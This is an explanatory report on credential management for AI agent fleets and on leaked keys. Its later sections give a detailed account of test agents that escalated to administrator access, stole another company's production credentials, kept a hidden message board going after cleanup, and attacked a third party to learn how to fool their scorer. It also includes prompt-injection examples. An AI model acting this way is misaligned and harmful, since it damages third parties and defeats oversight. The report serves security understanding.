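# Identity, credentials and revocation for fleets of AI agents

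## What an agent's identity and credentials are

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human direction. The tools are ordinary software, such as databases, code repositories and payment services. Most of them refuse any request without a credential, which is anything a program presents to prove its identity or its right to act, such as a key, token, password or certificate. Identity management for agents means issuing those credentials, limiting what they allow, recording their use and withdrawing them. Companies have done this for employees and conventional software for decades. Agents make it harder, partly because one organisation may run thousands of them (its fleet), and many exist for only a few minutes.

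The rules are still in draft. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public basic questions, including what information an agent's identity should contain and whether that identity should outlast a single task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

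### One request, from an agent to a database

A hypothetical company runs 2,000 agent instances, each a running copy of an agent program. They run on a Kubernetes cluster, a pool of machines where the Kubernetes software places programs and restarts them if they fail. An orchestrator, a program that receives tasks and starts agents to do them, creates and removes instances all day. The agents use a code host, cloud storage and a customer database.

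A support employee at this company wants to know why a customer paid twice in March, and the orchestrator starts a billing agent to find out. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that follows. It is a working draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The agent program sends the model the employee's question and a description of the available tools. The model picks a tool, here a database query for that customer's March payments. The program sends the query, passes the result back to the model, and repeats until the model or the program's own logic ends the task. The model never contacts the database itself, and Kasselman and colleagues add that it must never have access to the agent's credentials, because hostile text could manipulate it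 into disclosing them.

When the query arrives, the database (or a gateway in front of it) handles identification, authentication, authorisation and logging. Identification means reading the agent's name from the request. Authentication means checking that the sender owns that name, which requires a secret or cryptographic proof because anyone can type a name. Authorisation means deciding whether this agent, working for this employee, may read these payment records. Logging means recording the request and the decision.

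Authentication and authorisation are separate checks, though people often conflate them. In the PostgreSQL database's documentation, a checking module first establishes that a trusted party issued the token, and fails immediately if it cannot. Only then does it check that the token's scope, the set of actions and resources a credential allows, covers access to the database. If one of the company's coding agents asks for the March payments, the database should refuse even if the agent can prove which agent it is. Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software is asking reveals very little about whether to allow the request, and that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning which person granted it.

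Kasselman and colleagues say each log entry should give at least the agent's identifier, the user it acts for (if any), the resource, the action requested, the decision, the time and a reference that links related requests. It should also give any risk assessment behind the decision and the cause of any later withdrawal of access. But services often log an agent's call in a way that makes it indistinguishable from the user's own action, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login. In the billing case, such a log would show the support employee reading payments that the employee never opened.

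### Keys, signatures and tokens

The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string that the resource compares with its own record. It is usually long-lived, meaning that it works until somebody withdraws it. It is also poor evidence of identity because, as NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* points out, any person or service that obtains the key can use it. A bearer token has the same weakness, but it normally expires and can carry a scope.

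A public-key signature lets a program prove that it holds a private key without revealing the key. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message but cannot produce a new signature. A certificate is a statement, signed by a trusted issuer, that a public key belongs to a particular name until a set date. An agent that presents a certificate must also sign a fresh message with its private key, so someone who has copied only the certificate cannot impersonate the agent.

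A JSON Web Token (JWT) is usually a short signed text containing statements called claims. For the billing query, the claims would name the company's authorisation server as issuer, the billing agent as client, the support employee as subject and the customer database as audience. They would also limit the scope to reading payments and set an expiry time, perhaps ten minutes away. Anyone who obtains the token can read it, but any change invalidates the signature. A signed token can still be a bearer token, because the signature proves who issued it, not who holds it now. A sender-constrained token also requires proof that the sender holds a particular private key.

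The layout of the claims is not fully settled. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's name in the client field. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, puts it in a separate "actor" field. Both put the user in the subject field, so a database that reads the wrong field for the agent may record only the user.

The issuer is the service that creates and signs tokens, and the resource is the service that holds the data and checks the tokens. PostgreSQL identifies each issuer by a web address, and one server can host several issuers for customers who do not trust one another. Since the resource needs only the issuer's public key, a single issuer can serve the code host, the cloud storage and the database. However, anyone who obtains the issuer's private key, the signing key, can create valid tokens in any agent's name.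 A resource that checks signatures without contacting the issuer also cannot detect that the issuer has withdrawn a token. PostgreSQL's documentation warns that nobody can centrally revoke tokens under this arrangement, and suggests limiting how long they stay valid. Alternatively, the resource can check each token with the issuer, but this adds traffic and requires the issuer to be reachable.

### How an agent differs from an ordinary service

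Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, the usual term for a running program, and their draft mostly combines existing standards. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, want identity infrastructure for agents designed from first principles. They still rate workload identity as the most mature way to authenticate an agent. A program receives this kind of identity because of what it is and where it runs, and SPIFFE is the main open standard for it. Their objection is that authentication establishes which program is connecting but not what it is about to do.

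With an ordinary service, an administrator can mostly tell from the code what access it needs. An invoicing program runs the same queries every night, so the administrator can grant access to exactly those tables. But a billing agent composes its queries at run time. Booth and colleagues ask how to define the least access an agent needs when its actions may not be fully predictable, and they leave the question open. NIST's later post describes agents trying several paths to a goal, sometimes with tools or data that nobody expected them to use.

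An agent also reads text that strangers wrote. The customer's complaint goes into the model's context and may contain instructions to the model, an attack called prompt injection. In an example from the Coalition for Secure AI, injected text makes an invoice agent with broad write access alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments. The attacker doesn't need to steal or forge a credential, and every authentication check succeeds. Only a narrower scope or a separate approval for payments would have limited the damage.

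The billing agent may work for a support employee in the morning and a finance manager in the afternoon, then run overnight on a schedule with no user. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore separates the agent's own rights from those it exercises on someone else's behalf. This works when the agent serves one user at a time, but South notes that no popular protocol supports an agent that serves several people with different permissions at once, as in a shared chat channel.

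The billing agent might also start a second agent to search the company's code for the bug that caused the double payment. Authority then passes along a delegation chain, from the employee to the first agent to the second. Flanagan asks what a service needs to know about the last agent in the chain.

Finally, operators can copy agents. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a container image (the packaged program), a saved model or an API key can exist in any number of copies with no cryptographic difference between them. Operators can copy ordinary services too, but those copies keep behaving alike, while each copy of an agent builds up its own conversation and makes its own choices. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a further problem, which is that an agent restored from a saved state can hold a single-use token it has no memory of having already used.

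### Four identities behind one request

If somebody at the invented company asks who read the March payments, there are at least four correct answers.

| Identity | In the invented company | Who shares it | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One version of a language model | Possibly all 2,000 instances | Hash (digital fingerprint) of the model's weights |
| Agent software | The billing agent's code, instructions and tools | Every billing agent | Signed list of code and configuration |
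| Running instance | The one copy started for this task | Nobody else | Short-lived certificate or token |
| User | The support employee | Any agent working for that employee | The employee's login, carried in the token |

Otsuka and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions and argue that confusing the levels leads to mismatched solutions. The model is the least useful of the four for controlling access, because two deployments of the same weights count as the same model even if their instructions differ. A database that admitted requests based only on the model would also admit requests from every other company using that model.

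It is harder to decide whether an identity should belong to the software or to each running instance. OAuth, the common standard for granting programs limited access through tokens, gives each client an identifier, but Flanagan concedes that standards specialists have not always been precise about whether it identifies the software or the instance. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a separate identity for each instance, so that permissions and audit records attach to that instance. Yet the same paper allows collaborating agents to share one service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. A sensible compromise for the invented company would be to grant permissions by software, because every billing agent needs the same tables, and to log actions by instance, because investigators need to know which copy caused an incident. Many real organisations can do neither.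 In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite second-hand, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys.

It is also unclear how much of an agent can change before it becomes a different agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) locates identity in an agent's durable memory and code, so it remains the same agent when it gets a new model or moves to another server. The Coalition for Secure AI wants the identity of higher-risk agents bound to their exact code and model, and would block high-impact actions if the loaded model does not match the approved one. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, points out that it is uncertain which copy is the original when somebody copies the weights alone, the weights and instructions, or the whole conversation so far. A user who wants a familiar assistant may well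 prefer the first view. The Coalition's view seems safer for access to a customer database, because tests on one model give little assurance about its replacement. Which copy is the original matters less for such access, provided that each running copy has its own credential.

The main questions about any credential in a fleet are who issues it, what it allows, who can copy it, who notices misuse, and how fast somebody can stop it. Suppose the invented company takes the quickest route and gives all 2,000 instances one API key for the customer database. An administrator issues the key once, by hand. It gives every instance the full access of the database account, even coding agents that never need customer data. Any program or person that can read the configuration file containing the key can copy it. Every request appears in the log under the same name, so misuse by one instance looks like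 the ordinary work of the other 1,999. Withdrawing the key cuts off the whole fleet from the database at once, which gives the administrator a strong reason to hesitate.

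## How long-lived keys and service accounts are leaked and misused

The shared database key at the invented company starts in one configuration file. A developer copies the file to a laptop to test a change, then saves the whole folder, including the key, to the code host. The build system packs the same file into a container image. When a billing agent fails, it writes its connection details, including the key, to an error log, and an engineer pastes the key into a chat channel so that a colleague can try the query by hand. Nobody has stolen anything yet, but the key is now in six places and the company has no list of them.

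A hardcoded secret is a credential written in readable form into code or configuration. Security companies publish many of the large counts of these, and GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) is the most detailed here. GitGuardian scans code for leaked credentials and sells software for managing and replacing them, so it benefits from alarming totals. But it can also see private repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history), which most outside researchers cannot. In 2025, 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored contained at least one hardcoded secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The internal repositories presumably belong to its customers, who may not be typical. Still, GitGuardian plausibly explains the difference by saying that developers take less care with code they expect only colleagues to read.

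Most secrets leaked in chat and ticketing tools do not also appear in code. GitGuardian found that 28% of the incidents it recorded inside organisations arose entirely outside code, in products such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, and only 4% involved a secret that appeared both there and in code. By the company's own risk score, 56.7% of the incidents outside code were critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code. People often paste keys into chat during urgent repairs, which tend to involve important systems.

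Removing a leaked key from public view doesn't disable it. GitGuardian also searched code servers and container registries (stores of packaged programs) that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. It found about 80,000 credentials, of which some 10,000 still worked. Several kept working after the owner had closed public access to the server.

### What the count of public leaks measures

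GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code), which anyone can read, during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Its software looks for known patterns, such as the fixed prefix that some providers put on their keys, and uses a machine-learning classifier for passwords and other strings with no standard format. Where a pattern produces many false alarms, the software counts a secret only after an extra check on its first appearance. The company excludes repositories with abnormal leak rates, and it reran its improved filter on data back to 2021 to make the years comparable. It reports that the filter's precision is about 99%, based on internal tests.

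People are leaking more keys mainly because they are publishing much more code. Public commits grew by 43% over the same year, to 1.94 billion, while the number of secrets per thousand commits fell from about 16 to about 15. The total therefore doesn't show that developers became more careless. GitGuardian gives some of the credit for the stable rate to GitHub's push protection, which blocks common kinds of credentials before they become public. The total also doesn't measure how many of the keys work or how many organisations were harmed.

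Leaked credentials for AI services grew faster than leaked credentials overall. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 of them in 2025, up 81%, including 113,000 keys for the Chinese model provider DeepSeek. Some of the rise may come from better detection, since the company added 105 detectors that year, many of them for AI services. But AI applications can also be expected to add keys, because a typical one calls a model, a search service, a database and perhaps a monitoring tool, and each issues its own credential.

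Agents often keep such credentials in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools and data. These files list the tools and how to reach them, and popular setup guides show readers how to put the key directly in the file. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked when it found them. Of the working secrets, 14% were PostgreSQL connection strings, which can contain a database's address, user name and password in one line. Of the types GitGuardian found, this is the most worrying for the invented company. Secrets in these files made up less than a thousandth of the year's total, although 2025 was the first full year in which people used the protocol.

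GitGuardian's best-known finding about coding agents is less reliable than it appears. The company reports that 3.2% of commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret in 2025, about twice the 1.5% average for all public commits. But its monthly figures peak at 31 secrets per thousand commits (3.1%) in August, and a yearly average can't exceed the highest month if both measure the same thing. Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long for much of the year, which left more room for a secret in each. The elevated rate in mid-2025 may well be real, but it had fallen to 13 per thousand by December, level with human developers.

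Other researchers have found the same problem in different ways. Truffle Security, which also sells secret-scanning software, searched a November 2025 archive of public web pages and found more than 2,800 working Google API keys, according to Digital Watch's *Google API keys exposed after Gemini privilege expansion*. Demirkapi's *Secrets and Shadows* describes three years of independent research that found weaknesses at tens of thousands of organisations, including Samsung, Nvidia and Google. That number covers abandoned web addresses as well as hardcoded secrets, so it isn't directly comparable with GitGuardian's. Demirkapi blames insecure defaults in cloud services, whereas GitGuardian puts more weight on the developer who accepts and publishes the code. The MCP setup guides support Demirkapi's view, because a developer who follows them exactly still ends up with a key in a file.

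### Why leaked keys keep working

In January 2026 GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and 64% of them still worked. The share was 66% for credentials from 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. A year earlier, nearly 70% of the 2022 group had still worked, so the share fell by only about six percentage points in twelve months. It seems that owners who replace a leaked key mostly do so early, and that a key that still works after the first year or so has a good chance of working for several more.

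The retest covers only credentials that leaked in public and that GitGuardian can check automatically with the provider, which excludes passwords for private servers, for example. Many of the surviving keys may belong to abandoned hobby projects and open nothing of value. More than half of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 had made their first commit that year, so beginners make up a large part of the population. The 64% is therefore not an estimate of the share of companies' important keys that stay exposed. The retest does show that a leaked key usually keeps working unless somebody acts, and that most owners in this sample did not act.

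Withdrawing a key is often technically easy. At the invented company, the administrator could disable the database key with one command. But the log records every request under the same name, so the administrator can't tell whether the key also supports a nightly finance report, a contractor's script or an old container that somebody will restart next month. Disabling the key might stop customer support within seconds, and everyone would know who did it. Leaving it alone will probably cause no visible trouble that day. GitGuardian describes the same calculation among its customers, for whom "do nothing" is the choice that breaks nothing, because copies of the key are in build systems, images and suppliers' software.

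A more careful administrator would issue a second key, move each program to it, and withdraw the old key only once the log shows no further use of it. This is slow and depends on finding every copy of the old key. Even a capable security team can miss some, as Cloudflare did when it replaced thousands of credentials in 2023.

Sometimes the owner of a leaked key doesn't respond. GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with public logs of website certificates, and found that 4.5% of the keys matched a certificate from a trusted issuer. About 2,600 of those certificates were still valid in September 2025. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than one in ten replied. It then went to the certificate issuers, which revoked all of the certificates. No outsider could do the same for the invented company's database key, because the company issued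 that key itself.

Reliable figures for the age of keys inside organisations are harder to find. Of the policy breaches that GitGuardian's product for managing software identities flagged among its customers, 60.4% involved long-lived secrets overdue for replacement. That is not a share of all keys, and it covers only organisations that bought a product designed to flag such problems. Overdue replacement still appears to be a much more common finding than public leakage, which made up 5.2% of the breaches.

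### How soon a thief uses a key

Attackers can try a leaked key soon after they find it. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports an experiment that placed decoy access keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS) on a server that looked like ordinary AI infrastructure and monitored it for five days in May 2026. Attackers tried most of the keys they collected against AWS in under 90 seconds, and six independently built attack systems followed the same routine. This is one blog's result from one short deployment, so the exact time means little. The time is also measured from when an attacker collects the key, not from when the owner exposes it, so a key in an obscure repository might go unnoticed for months before an attacker finds it and tries it within 90 seconds.

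Real intrusions are similarly fast after the first login. In late 2025, attackers found credentials that a company had stored carelessly in the cloud and used them to gain administrator rights over its AWS environment in eight minutes, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026). The account comes from Sysdig, a cloud security vendor, which saw several signs that the attackers used language models throughout. Underhill (2026), in *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*, presents the case as evidence that AI shortens attacks. AI may do so, but one case without a comparison can't show how long the same attackers would have needed without it.

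Attackers can be quick without AI if the stolen account already has broad rights. TechRadar's *AWS systems targeted by crypto mining scam using hijacked IAM credentials* describes an Amazon investigation of thieves who used highly privileged AWS credentials to mine cryptocurrency at the owners' expense. Most of the mining programs were running within minutes of the first access. A security team that reviews leaked keys once a day would be too late in all of these cases.

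Stolen keys for AI models have their own market. In October 2026 the security company Bitsight described a hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, so the keys' owners pay for scans of other people's systems. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the tool's seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 hosts, which Bitsight could not verify. However well the tool works, it gives thieves a reason to steal model keys that give no access to private data, and the owner may not notice until the bill arrives.

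### Three thefts at scale

Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* attributes 83% of compromises in the second half of 2025 to identity failures. This broad category includes tricking staff over the phone as well as stealing tokens from outside software suppliers. Three cases from that half-year show how much attackers can reach with stolen software credentials.

Shai-Hulud was a worm that spread through npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. A new wave began on 24 November 2025. When a developer or a build server installed an infected package, the malware collected the credentials on that machine and posted them to GitHub repositories that it created with stolen tokens. It spread by using developers' stolen publishing tokens to infect their packages.

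GitGuardian later analysed the stolen data from 6,943 machines. It found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, and at least 3,760 of them still worked at the time. About 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and each live secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build outputs and tool caches. The live secrets included 581 GitHub personal access tokens, which can let whoever holds them read and change code.

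These numbers cover only machines that installed an infected package, but they are rare direct evidence of where keys accumulate. Of these machines, 59% were automated build servers rather than personal computers. A build server often needs credentials for many projects because it fetches, tests and deploys code, and it may run for months without anyone logging in. Recorded Future (2026), another security vendor, likewise lists public leaks and compromised developer workstations among the usual sources of credentials in cloud intrusions. Coding agents now work on these machines, with access to many of the same files.

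In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Drift, a chat product for sales teams owned by the company Salesloft. Drift's customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records, and each token let Drift fetch data without anyone logging in again. The attackers used the tokens to export records from hundreds of organisations, then searched the records for more passwords and keys. The theft involved no infected computers at the victims, and the requests appeared to Salesforce to come from an application that each customer had approved. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens later that month, which stopped the theft but also disconnected every legitimate user of the product.

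In October 2025 a criminal group copied 570 gigabytes from an internal code server belonging to the consulting arm of Red Hat, a software company. The theft covered 28,000 repositories and affected about 800 organisations, according to GitGuardian. The files included reports on clients' systems that contained API keys, database credentials and network settings. The group said it had used these to enter clients' systems, but it had reason to exaggerate. The clients didn't run the server, so each had to find out which of its credentials a consultant had written down, perhaps years earlier, before it could replace them.

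### Attackers who send agents to look for keys

Criminals have long used automated tools to collect credentials. Security Magazine describes one operation that stole more than 10,000 repositories, along with credentials for cloud and email providers. AI agents can also handle errors and choose the next step without waiting for a person.

Anthropic reported an early case in August 2025, in which a criminal used Claude Code to harvest credentials and enter networks, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, describes a larger one. An attacker, probably after money, broke into one organisation's cloud infrastructure and used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to set up a group of agents there. The agents took thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed technical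 problems without an operator, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* adds that people usually associate this speed and scale with larger, better-funded groups.

Morris explains in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that defenders rely partly on the pauses while an attacker reads results and decides what to try next, and that agents shorten those pauses. If the attacker finishes in an afternoon, a company that takes two days to agree to revoke a key has lost most of its chance to limit the damage.

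By autumn 2026 attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves. ARTEX, an open-source set of agents for penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), appeared in late July. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that abused it, including for credential attacks. Moses, at Amazon, reports that a network of decoy servers received requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. The requests contained the agents' working memory from criminal campaigns, so the agents were leaking their operators' information too.

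TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* gives the clearest account of ARTEX-style agents searching for cloud keys. AntiFox is a modified copy of ARTEX. The security company Arctic Wolf saw attackers use it to search application files on compromised web servers for database logins and other secrets, then try the logins on internal production databases. In other cases, the attackers already had working AWS credentials and used AntiFox to list what those credentials could access. Amazon replied that its services had worked as designed and that the credentials came from customers' compromised applications. It advised customers to keep long-term keys out of application configuration. Amazon has an interest in blaming its customers, but the advice is sound because an agent that reads a configuration file gains much less if the file contains no long-term key.

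### Permission, ownership and sharing

Automatic expiry would have disabled most of the keys from 2022 without anyone having to decide to revoke them. It would have helped less against an attacker who needs only eight minutes. In the faster cases, the damage depended mainly on what the credential allowed the attacker to do.

A key's permissions can also grow after it has leaked. For years developers put Google API keys openly into web pages, because the keys mostly identified a website to services such as Maps and people regarded them as harmless. Digital Watch reports that when a developer later enabled Google's Gemini models in the same project, the old keys could also authenticate to Gemini and, researchers warned, reach private data. An earlier security review that had correctly judged the keys harmless would then have been out of date.

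Excess permission is especially dangerous in services that host tools for many agents. GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw in Smithery, a popular registry of MCP servers, that exposed a token with far more access than it needed. Anyone who held the token could run code on all of the hosted servers, of which there were more than 3,000, and reach the keys of thousands of customers. The researchers disclosed the flaw, and they reported that this access was possible, not that a theft had occurred. Smaller operators make the same mistake. When the agent program OpenClaw became popular in January 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in its users' public workspaces. One gave full control of a financial technology company's Kubernetes cluster, and another gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation.

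Credentials tend to lack a clear owner when two organisations are involved. GitGuardian linked developers at 13 consulting firms to 1,834 leaks that it rated critical or highly sensitive, and some developers had used personal accounts outside their firm's control. A consultant may know that a client's key has leaked but be unable to revoke it, while the client, who can revoke it, may not know about the leak. Within one company, an employee who created a service account may leave while the account keeps running.

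These risks are greater when a key is shared. Larsen, a threat analyst at Google, describes attacks in 2026 on KnowledgeDeliver, a learning management system whose installations all contained the same hardcoded key. An attacker who knew the key could forge data that any installation reachable from the internet would accept. A customer could protect its own installation by changing the key, but this did not protect the others. The invented company could not protect even one of its 2,000 agents this way.

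## How AI agents come to copy, share and keep credentials

The thefts described so far involved outsiders who wanted an organisation's keys, but an organisation's own agents can also spread them, sometimes with no attacker involved. An agent may keep a key it found by accident, reveal one in response to hostile text, collect keys that help with its task, or gain the ability to create new ones.

### Four routes, and what each requires of the agent

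Accidental copies of credentials usually start with an ordinary tool. Suppose a billing agent's query fails, and the database software returns an error message that includes the password. The agent program adds the message to the model's context, the text the model works from. If the agent saves notes for later runs, they may include the password. If it starts a second agent and passes on the conversation, that agent gets the password too. The logging system also stores everything. This can happen even though the model doesn't need the password and may never mention it. Kasselman and colleagues' rule that the model must never have access to credentials would prevent this, but only if every tool keeps credentials out of its replies.

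With a hosted model, the password also leaves the company. Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets, avoided this in July 2026 when it used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran a downloadable model on its own machines, so none of the credentials in the logs left its environment.

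An attacker can use prompt injection, described earlier, to get an agent to reveal a key even when the agent has no harmful goal. For example, a malicious customer might write a complaint that asks the billing agent to include its settings in the reply. Good figures are scarce. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's summary of Anthropic's own tests, gives a success rate of 0.41% for prompt injection in coding work, compared with 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8. The rate isn't specific to credentials, and an attacker who can reach many agents can try many times. A credential broker would make requests on the agent's behalf without showing it the key, so the agent couldn't reveal it.

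An agent may also collect keys because they help it do its task. If the billing agent's token doesn't cover archived invoices, the agent might use a finance key it finds in a shared folder. It would still be trying to explain the double payment for the support employee. It might also use an administrator account or a signing key to create a token with the access it lacks. This is harder to undo, because the agent can still create another key after the company withdraws every key it knows about.

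None of these routes requires an agent with a goal of its own. Accidental copying and hostile text don't require anything to be wrong with the agent's goals. Collecting or creating keys can begin with an honest mistake, since a key in a folder is rarely labelled with who may use it. If the agent recognises that the key is off limits and uses it anyway, its behaviour is misaligned, but it may still be trying only to finish the task its operator set. This last case has the most evidence.

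### One credential shared by many agents

The evidence comes mainly from an incident at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, between May and July 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August. It also let in outside investigators from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

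OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, which are isolated computers with little or no internet access. It ran its own copy of Artifactory, a service that fetches and stores software packages, so that agents could still install software. Many of the workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential.

On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and Artifactory became a message board. The shared credential already let them write files, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. On 13 May an agent looking for the same file used a Hugging Face token exposed on the internet. On 26 May agents found six such tokens and used them to write to Hugging Face. At about that time an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access, but the people who led the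 response in July did not know about the board.

On 26 June, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into an administrator token, then created two administrator accounts. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, but staff traced the activity to a security test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, nine days after they first gained administrator access. Its investigation began because the agents' traffic had knocked Artifactory out of service.

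OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flaw and rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the message board. It resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet through Artifactory again. Later that day they rebuilt the message board out of folder names, which they could create without logging in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Revocation had stopped the old credentials from giving access, but the agents no longer needed them because Artifactory was still connected to the internet and every agent could still write to it.

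### From leaked tokens to production credentials

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens, by OpenAI's count, in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them on the board for other agents. Wijk and colleagues, who had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing their own, mention two working credentials, and neither report explains the difference. The users had presumably leaked the tokens by mistake and never revoked them, like the owners of most of the keys in GitGuardian's retest.

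These tokens belonged to ordinary users, but they let agents upload data to Hugging Face. Flaws in how Hugging Face processed that data then exposed credentials for its production systems. On 11 July agents posted the first of these credentials on the board 26 minutes after obtaining them. By the following afternoon they had database passwords, cloud credentials, a key to Hugging Face's private network, a key to its code repositories, tokens for its internal messaging service and dozens of keys for other companies' services.

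The agents often used one credential to get another. The private-network key, for example, let them reach code repositories that Hugging Face had closed to outside connections. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one part of the system to administrator-level access across several clusters. On 9 July they had found a leaked credential for an account at another company's storage service, and over the next four days they used the account to store files and further credentials they had taken.

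Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. It had revoked and replaced the affected credentials but did not know who was running the agents. A leaked bearer token can identify the user it belongs to, but not the agent using it. OpenAI did not know who was running the agents either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

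On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the storage account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and the companies began to realise they were investigating the same incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, calls this his favourite detail. The episode also shows how little the credentials revealed about who was using them.

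### A signing key left in a cache

On 13 July agents broke into the rebuilt Artifactory and took its signing key, which they used to forge an administrator token that Artifactory accepted. Agents also left key material, the means to decrypt it and token-creation code in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone in the environment could read without logging in.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found this material during a separate test and created a new administrator token. OpenAI points out that the agents didn't need to keep a hidden program running inside Artifactory, because they could create new administrator credentials at any time. The same day, agents gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 secrets from its cloud store, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

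OpenAI's monitoring had flagged unusual activity around Artifactory's identities that day. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. Removing the accounts alone would not have been enough while the stolen signing key still worked.

OpenAI's dates suggest that the problem was late detection: the agents took the key a week after the cleanup that followed the first break-in, and OpenAI did not discover the theft until its investigation began on 19 July. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, instead blames the cleanup for leaving the signing material behind.

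Copies also remained on the public internet. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published by a group of independent researchers in September 2026, reported that agents had created almost a million web links, mostly through a link-shortening site, to hold pieces of code and data, including Hugging Face keys. The links had stayed public for more than two months. One agent had labelled server resources and credentials "LOOT". Hugging Face had not known about this list of links, but it confirmed that it had revoked all the keys in July, which it could do without finding every copy.

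### How many agents took part, and how they reasoned

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells.

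Most agents in the test therefore never joined in. But of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Agents mostly came to the board when they were stuck. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Of these, 97 wanted information about, or access to, the program that would score their work, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Another motive, found in 66 agents, was interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 agents mentioned helping others. The investigators had little time to check the model's classifications, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but they suggest that agents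 mostly valued credentials as a way to get something else.

The agents had already worked out the answers the test required, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier.

Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. OpenAI quoted one agent's reasoning: "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent refused to join the attack. Another held a key that could have deleted Hugging Face's machines and decided not to delete them, but it kept using its other stolen credentials. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.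 One of them reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

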